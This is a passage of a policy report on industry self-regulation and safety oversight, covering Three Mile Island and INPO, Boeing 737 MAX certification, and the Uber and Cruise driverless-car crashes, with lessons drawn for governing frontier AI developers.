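Finally, the FDA was already able to act. Its inspectors had recovered nearly all of the elixir under a law that barely allowed it, and one of its medical officers had kept thalidomide off the US market. Congress was giving more power to an agency that had just used its existing powers well, which was easier to vote for than a new agency with no record.

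## Three Mile Island, 1979: an accident that strengthened industry self-regulation

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The federal government could already deny a nuclear plant a license or shut it down, so nuclear operators had never governed themselves the way American AI developers do. After the accident, the operators added a demanding system of self-regulation to federal regulation, and AI companies and their advisers now cite that system as a model.

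### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, which suggested that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators wrongly concluded from other instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half the core melted. The plant released little radiation, and nobody died.

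Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, blamed the operators, since the core would probably have survived if they had left the emergency pumps alone. The plant's owner replied that a valve had stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor in 1977, that operators there had made a similar mistake, and that the manufacturer had not passed on a clear warning. The owner sued. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the case began to expose failings on both sides, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement to prevent further damage to the industry.

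President Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported the commission's conclusion that the main cause was "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The commission faulted institutions as well as the operators. It found that the utility had trained the operators poorly, that the manufacturer had failed to act on the lessons of 1977, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it.

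The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called for a new regulatory agency with strict standards. But it warned that a plant could meet every government requirement and still be unsafe, so the industry had to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, complained that the commission had avoided clear answers and noted that the industry was relieved.

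Public regulation became stricter at the same time as self-regulation. President Carter kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and strengthened its chairman's authority. The agency retained its licensing power and issued a long list of new requirements. Ten years later, the NRC (1989) still listed control-room improvements that one Pennsylvania plant had to finish before it could restart.

### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

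The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the Kemeny report. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO's early years, the political scientist Joseph Rees considers the institute a surprising success. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities saw that the worst-run plant could destroy public confidence in all the others, which is what Rees means by his title. They also had reason to fear tougher government regulation, so INPO partly fits the theory that industries regulate themselves to pre-empt it.

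The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and described how it worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team analysed the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. They examined management and working habits as well as machinery, and watched crews deal with simulated emergencies. The plant then had to explain how it would fix each problem. INPO passed useful lessons on to other plants without naming the site.

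INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO announced only the 1s. One chief executive described the effect as getting "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives could also lend staff to help the weak plant recover.

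Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to listen to INPO. They insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which they jointly owned. NEIL could see INPO's grades and charged less to insure sites with good ones. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to prove to NEIL that it had equivalent oversight and would probably have lost its cover.

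If persuasion and higher premiums failed, the NRC could close the plant. INPO met with the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

### INPO and the Peach Bottom plant

INPO's best-known action against a failing operator concerned Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to the company's board about the plant's history. A senior executive of the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

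| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found that performance was declining and told the company's top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO inspected early and gave the plant its lowest grade |
| June 1986 | The NRC sent the company a report that criticised its management |
| October 1986 | INPO saw some improvement and raised the plant by one grade |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift |
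| September 1987 | INPO found many of the old problems and returned the plant to the lowest grade |
| January 1988 | Pate blamed the company's senior management and said that reorganising the same managers would not be enough |

Several top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities learned that INPO could help force out a company's leaders. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO arranged the removals by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Pate's letter suggests a more open method. He sent a copy to every board member and asked the company to show it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders.

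The letter also shows how little INPO achieved by itself. INPO had warned the company privately for more than two years, and the plant kept running for 15 months after it first received the lowest grade. INPO had raised that grade a few months before the shutdown. Company interviews later described a control room where operators played video games and, on one occasion, everyone was asleep. The reports that closed the plant came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to improve the operators' conduct. They went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act. After the shutdown, INPO's warnings had much more influence because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

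### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved a good deal after 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that the industry had cut its collective radiation accident rates to about a sixth of their 1980s level and greatly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns. No American reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so safer operation could also save utilities money.

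It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and every utility with a reactor joined INPO, so no American plant had the new rules without INPO's inspections. If a plant had half as many emergency shutdowns in 1990 as in 1980, the cause might have been training that INPO recommended, a control room redesign that the NRC required, or the crew's ten additional years of experience.

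Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is strong praise from a regulator, but Nieh has also cited the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. If the NRC carries out those plans, the results may show more clearly how well INPO works with less government supervision.

### Secrecy and candour

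INPO does not publish its grades, so people who live near a plant cannot find out whether it received a 1 or a 4. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders cannot properly test either criticism without seeing the inspection reports.

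INPO's defenders reply that inspectors depend on candour. A plant manager who expects to see his mistakes in the newspaper has good reason to hide them. A federal appeals court gave weight to this argument in 1992, when it allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. A project of Public Citizen had sued to see them.

The reply is persuasive for ordinary mistakes, which staff can often conceal and other plants need to hear about. It is weaker for a plant with repeated poor grades. Philadelphia Electric was still defensive after years of confidentiality, and in December 1987 it at first refused to show INPO the company's own investigation of the sleeping operators. INPO could have published the names of plants that failed two inspections in a row while still sharing lessons anonymously, although this might have made some managers more guarded.

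### What AI developers could copy

Trout argues that one careless AI company could likewise discredit its whole industry, but that each company is tempted to cut corners because its competitors would suffer much of the damage. He works for a company that insures AI and favours making such insurance compulsory, so he has a stake in the comparison. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that voluntary industry bodies can help by using the companies' own expertise.

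Inspections would be the easiest part to copy. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor, which the largest AI developers could easily afford. Because there are only a handful of companies, their chief executives could also meet in private to hear how each company had performed. The practical difficulty is finding inspectors. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of INPO's advisory board doubts that AI companies would lend out key employees or risk exposing their intellectual property. He thinks a well-paid permanent staff could do the work instead, because enough leading engineers care about keeping AI safe.

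Competition makes peer inspections like INPO's harder to arrange among AI developers. Electric utilities mostly served separate areas, so an inspector from one had little to gain from another's secrets. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector might learn how a rival trains its models. The Oil & Gas Journal made a similar point about copying INPO for offshore drilling, and added that antitrust law is less of a problem for regulated utilities than for oil companies. INPO's inspectors also examined a small number of well-understood reactor designs, while AI developers still lack an agreed way to measure loss of control.

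AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared insurance, and probably could not create one on the same scale without a law. Reddy explains in a newsletter on AI liability that the Price-Anderson Act requires every licensed nuclear operator to contribute if damages from another operator's major accident exceed that operator's private insurance, so each has a financial stake in the others' safety. If OpenAI caused a disaster, Google might suffer from public anger, but it would not automatically owe part of the damages.

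An industry body also needs all the important companies to join, and even INPO can no longer count on that. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as this year, but an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early for that company to commit fully. A new AI developer could also decide it was too early to join, and unlike a reactor company, it would not first need approval from a licensing agency.

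The largest difference is that frontier AI has no regulator, at least in the United States. The European Commission can already order a model off the market. INPO's advisory board member thinks self-regulation works partly because industry fears government intervention, and that Washington seems to have lost the ability to make that threat credible. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four ways of governing AI and rated self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. It left open whether an industry consortium with independent auditors would do better.

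OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. But Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that the companies would need a law to protect them from antitrust claims, and that a federal agency must approve FINRA's rules. To copy FINRA fully, they would therefore need Congress to give a public agency similar authority over AI.

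## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020: self-certification cut back but kept

Congress long ago gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over aircraft makers, and no new airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. Boeing, like the nuclear operators, was therefore never self-governing. But the FAA lets makers' own employees exercise part of its authority, and Boeing's staff did much of the checking behind each certificate. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Congress tightened this arrangement instead of ending it.

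### How delegated certification works

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains that the FAA authorises companies to appoint representatives who check, on its behalf, that a design meets federal requirements. For example, if a Boeing engineer designs a new cockpit warning light, an authorised representative who is also a Boeing employee compares the design with the FAA's rules and signs a finding that it complies. The FAA may accept that finding and spend its time on something riskier.

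For this to work, the company has to tell the FAA which features are new or dangerous, so the agency knows what to examine itself. The representatives also have to speak up when safety would cost their employer money. Congress was confident enough in the system to extend it in October 2018, the month of the first crash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, that year's aviation law directed the FAA to reduce delays, partly by making full use of delegation.

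### One sensor and two crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down, and could do so repeatedly.

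This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. The fullest public account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its language is often harsh, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own records.

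### After the first crash

On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings that directed pilots to an existing emergency checklist. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day with much the same advice. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft but removed it. It later explained that a name missing from pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. The manuals didn't mention MCAS because Boeing had asked in 2016 to leave it out and the FAA had agreed. Most pilots and airlines first learned that MCAS existed on 10 November, when Boeing described it in a message to airlines that had asked for more information.

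When Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings in late November, Boeing responded by emphasising the airline's repairs to the aircraft and whether the crew had followed the checklist. A mechanic had indeed fitted a faulty second-hand sensor the day before the crash. The crew on the previous flight had saved the aircraft by switching off power to the system that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this for the next crew. Like the AI developers who blamed a misconfigured test, Boeing chose true causes outside its own design. The House committee concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had overemphasised the pilots' role and understated the flaws in the aircraft.

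In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, if nobody corrected MCAS, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix, because it thought its directive had reduced the risk enough. That reduction depended on pilots diagnosing the problem correctly. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It did not explain MCAS or require training on it, and the warnings pilots would see differed from those the checklist was written for.

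The FAA was also slow to examine MCAS. It began its first detailed review in January 2019 and had only a draft when the second aircraft, flight 302, crashed on 10 March. Boeing had proposed in January that pilots need only read written material about the system, and on 1 March the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

### Why grounding followed the second

The first crash had several plausible explanations. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and European regulators had banned it from their airspace for years. But Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation, and the plane that crashed had no known technical problems before the flight. The FAA's directive had been in force for four months by then, which suggested that better information for pilots was not enough.

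The FAA waited three days after the second crash to ground the aircraft. China, the European Union and Canada acted first, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after identifying similarities between the two crashes. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, still said after the second crash that the pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures, but by then Boeing could no longer keep the aircraft flying with that argument.

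The FAA already had the legal authority to ground the 737 MAX. But after the first crash, it did not clearly understand the MCAS flight-control software and was unwilling to act on its own estimate of the risk.

### What Boeing kept from the FAA

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result, although at least four of the authorised representatives knew about it.

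In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours after Boeing managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to remove it did not know about the change until after the Lion Air crash.

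Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training for pilots. If the FAA had required it, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, or at least $200 million for the 200 aircraft Southwest had on firm order.

Boeing broke no rule by withholding much of this information. The committee acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and the FAA's draft review found that the information Boeing had provided on MCAS complied with FAA regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. An honest audit of Boeing's compliance might therefore have missed the problem.

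The Justice Department brought a narrower case on 7 January 2021, charging Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new model. The department's release, *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), also announced a deferred prosecution agreement, which postpones the case while the company meets certain conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Settles 737 Max Fraud Charge With $2.5 Billion Agreement* (2021) reported that the department would dismiss the charge after three years if Boeing cooperated. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) notes that Boeing admitted concealing the changes to MCAS from the evaluation group.

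According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), the $2.5 billion included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. The agreement blamed two technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated the fraud. Boeing's new chief executive, David Calhoun, said in a memo that the conduct "isn't reflective of our employees as a whole" (quoted in Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*).

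This account is hard to reconcile with the committee's. The committee's staff found cost and schedule pressure throughout the programme, and the programme's leaders set the "design objective" of avoiding simulator training. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot, in 2022. The settlement is therefore good evidence that Boeing deceived the FAA, but weaker evidence that only a few people were responsible.

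### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020, about two years after the first crash. The act kept delegation but changed its conditions.

| Question | What the FAA gained | What stayed with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts for the FAA? | From 2022 it must approve each new representative, and can withdraw its approval at any time | The company proposes the candidates, who keep working for it or its suppliers |
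| How will pilots react if a critical system fails? | It must check the company's assumptions before delegating a finding on that system | Company staff can make the finding after this check, and routine tasks are exempt |
| What must the FAA know? | The company must disclose systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | Company staff still test the systems and write the safety assessments |
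| Who can end the arrangement? | It can limit, suspend or end a company's authorisation after an expert review | The authorisation continues unless the FAA acts |

Several of the Act's clauses clearly respond to the 737 MAX. Manufacturers must disclose when an aircraft relies on software to correct poor handling and meet the rules, which closely describes MCAS. They must also explain such systems in the pilots' manual. The check on assumptions about pilots would have given the FAA a reason to question whether pilots would respond within four seconds.

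The Congressional Research Service reports that the Act also bans employers from putting undue pressure on representatives, and repeals two of the 2018 provisions that had favoured faster certification and fuller delegation. A House summary, reproduced in AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, adds that FAA safety advisers must stay in contact with representatives during certification. A representative who is worried about a design therefore has someone outside the company to call.

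The penalties are weaker. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information faces a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, about what Boeing stood to lose on a single Southwest aircraft. The cost of another long grounding is probably a much stronger deterrent.

### The door plug and the return of authority in 2025

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. Factory workers had removed them to allow a repair.

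The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. It later capped production of the 737 MAX and put more inspectors in Boeing's factories. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, said it was time to re-examine delegation and raised the idea of having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections, somewhat like the licensed private assessors in the FRONTIER Act. The accident is only limited evidence against the 2020 reforms, because they dealt mostly with design and the failure was in manufacturing.

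A panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act reported the following month. Congress had given the FAA 30 days to convene it, but the agency took about two years. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its representatives so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay, so FAA approval had not removed the conflict of interest that comes with a company salary.

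The accident also came two days before the deferred prosecution agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then made a new agreement with Boeing that avoided a conviction, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

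By then the FAA had begun to return some authority to Boeing. Every new aircraft needs a certificate that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing's representatives issue them again for some aircraft, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. It argued that this would free inspectors to watch production more closely. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025, so at the start of 2026 Boeing still had delegated authority, while the FAA still issued some of the certificates for new aircraft.

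### Discredited or indispensable?

The crashes can be read as discrediting delegation. Four representatives knew about the simulator result and did not pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In a later FAA survey, 43% of the staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much. Congress evidently accepted part of this criticism, since it repealed provisions it had passed two years earlier.

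But giving the work back to the FAA would not have solved everything. The criminal case concerned fraud against FAA officials who were making a decision themselves and made a poor one because Boeing had kept them uninformed. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. A duty to disclose helps with the first problem, but neither disclosure nor a ban on delegation would stop an agency from deferring to the company it regulates.

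The other reading is that the FAA could not manage without Boeing's expertise. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. He was defending the existing system, so his estimate deserves some caution. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep experts, or 1.5% of Elwell's figure. The dependence was partly a budget choice, since Congress never seriously tried to build an agency that could do the work alone.

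This second reading explains the outcome better. Lawmakers had criticised the system, but they kept it even after 346 deaths and proof that Boeing had deceived its regulator, because the alternative was expensive and would have taken years to staff. They changed its terms after the crashes, particularly what Boeing must disclose and who approves its representatives. A new AI regulator would start with far fewer specialists than the FAA had, so even a law requiring approval before release might leave much of the testing to developers' own staff.

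## Cruise and Uber: driverless-car accidents under state permits

An airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, but no federal agency has to approve the software in a driverless car. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and at the time of the Uber and Cruise accidents none of those standards covered how well the software drove. The states decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. Arizona placed very few requirements on companies that tested there, while California required permits that it could revoke.

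### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as a safety driver. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them.

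The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each new label it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its drivers had seen people do so.

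When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for another second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The company relied on the safety driver to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a crash, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

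The Volvo had its own automatic braking, which Uber had disabled during tests because its radar could interfere with the radar in Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British testing organisation got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

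According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was using her phone to stream a television show that police identified as *The Voice*. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for doing little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers rarely checked the camera recordings of drivers, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in about eleven months. Uber's driverless-car division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department.

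An Arizona county attorney concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was accused of negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The courts therefore never ruled on whether Uber's decisions about braking and staffing were criminal.

Arizona's governor ordered Uber to suspend its tests eight days after the crash, although Uber had already stopped them itself. So Arizona, too, could halt one company quickly, and other companies kept testing there. But the state had no process for deciding which companies were safe enough to test. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit an application or describe its safety plans, and the state had still not created such a process when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight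 among the factors that contributed to the crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, needed permits from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire truck, the DMV halved the number of driverless cars Cruise could run in San Francisco, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

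On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise later maintained that the robotaxi could not have avoided hitting her. Even if that is right, the dragging was a separate failure in which the Nissan's driver had no part.

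Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials and the press. Cruise filed the resulting report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators.

### What Cruise said and left out

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan, so Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct them. Shortly after midnight, the company's press team drafted a statement that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team believed this at the time. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again with the woman beneath it. A few hours later, senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the public account. Press staff kept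 giving reporters the false sentence that afternoon, after senior members of the team had learned the truth.

Cruise also briefed several public bodies on 3 October, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

| Audience | What Cruise said or showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The press | A video that ended at about the moment of impact, and the false sentence | The dragging, which *Forbes* reported on 6 October after hearing of it from a local politician |
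| NHTSA | A full video that cut out during the meeting; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Any mention of the dragging in the meeting or in its first two written reports |
| DMV | The full video, according to most Cruise staff who attended; the DMV says the video ended at the first stop | Any clear mention of the dragging |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, followed by a discussion of the dragging | Nothing important |

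Cruise's staff had planned to show the video without explaining it and wait for questions. In notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it when the video failed. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video for the DMV, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end.

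The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. They blamed bad leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise's openness with the city agencies supports this conclusion, because a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to discuss it with the police. But according to the same report, two employees had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake.

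Dan Luu, who writes about the technology industry, thought Cruise had probably been more open than most big technology companies would have. If he is right, regulators in this field should not expect companies to volunteer the worst part of an accident. AI developers have similar incentives to withhold it.

### Suspension within 22 days

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars, immediately and indefinitely. The company could still test with a safety driver, and the DMV told it what it had to do to get the suspended permits back. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reported that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit.

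The DMV could act without a new law or a court's permission whenever it found an "unreasonable risk to public safety". That is a much lower bar than the imminent catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act would require for an emergency order against an AI model.

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept carrying passengers, though some officials wanted a broader response. San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) and again asked the CPUC to reverse its decision to let driverless taxis expand without limit. The CPUC instead let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024. Waymo probably benefited from a regulator that could punish Cruise alone, because a city without one might have felt it had to ban all driverless taxis or tolerate them all.

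California could also compare companies better than most regulators can, because companies that test driverless cars there must report their collisions and the state records how many miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, call these reports a rare reliable benchmark, since most databases of AI incidents depend on press coverage. But the duty to report was weaker for cars on deployment permits, the ones California trusted most. Cruise concluded that the DMV required written collision reports only for cars on testing permits, and its robotaxi was running on a deployment permit. It therefore filed no written description of the crash with the DMV, which had to rely on meetings and videos.

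### Did the incomplete account do more harm than the crash?

The California DMV cited both safety and disclosure when it suspended Cruise, so its stated reasons only partly support the common account that the cover-up was worse than the accident. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The first two were that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other two were conduct that made testing an unreasonable risk and the need to act at once. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also reported both safety and disclosure as reasons.

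The best evidence that the cover-up, rather than the crash itself, led to the suspension is how the DMV treated Cruise beforehand. In August the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet over a safety problem alone, and after the October crash it let the company keep operating for three weeks. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise might well have kept some of its cars on the road if it had described the dragging on 3 October and proposed a repair.

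The timing cannot settle the matter, though, because the DMV learned about the dragging and the omission together. A car that keeps driving with a person underneath is dangerous even if its owner reports it honestly. Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software, but its leaders refused and called the accident an extremely rare case. The company recalled 950 cars the following month to fix the software. NHTSA had the full video within a day of the crash and still opened a safety investigation on 16 October, which covered three other incidents involving pedestrians. *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) also reports that the suspension followed a series of accidents.

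The official penalties all concerned Cruise's incomplete reporting of the crash. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in its agreement with the Justice Department, about $2.1 million in total. Its settlement with the injured woman was $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports, so Cruise made larger direct payments for the crash itself than for its incomplete account of it.

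Neither sum was large for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a crowded market. Cruise's incomplete account probably turned a partial restriction into an indefinite suspension, but the business was expensive and had a safety defect, so it might have failed anyway.

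### Federal rules up to 2026

Neither accident led the federal government to require approval before driverless cars could use public roads. When Uber's car killed Herzberg, NHTSA was inviting companies to publish assessments of their own safety, which it neither required nor approved. These were much like AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks. The NTSB recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but NHTSA did not make them a condition for using the roads. The House passed a driverless-car bill in 2017, before the Uber crash, but it died in the Senate the following year.

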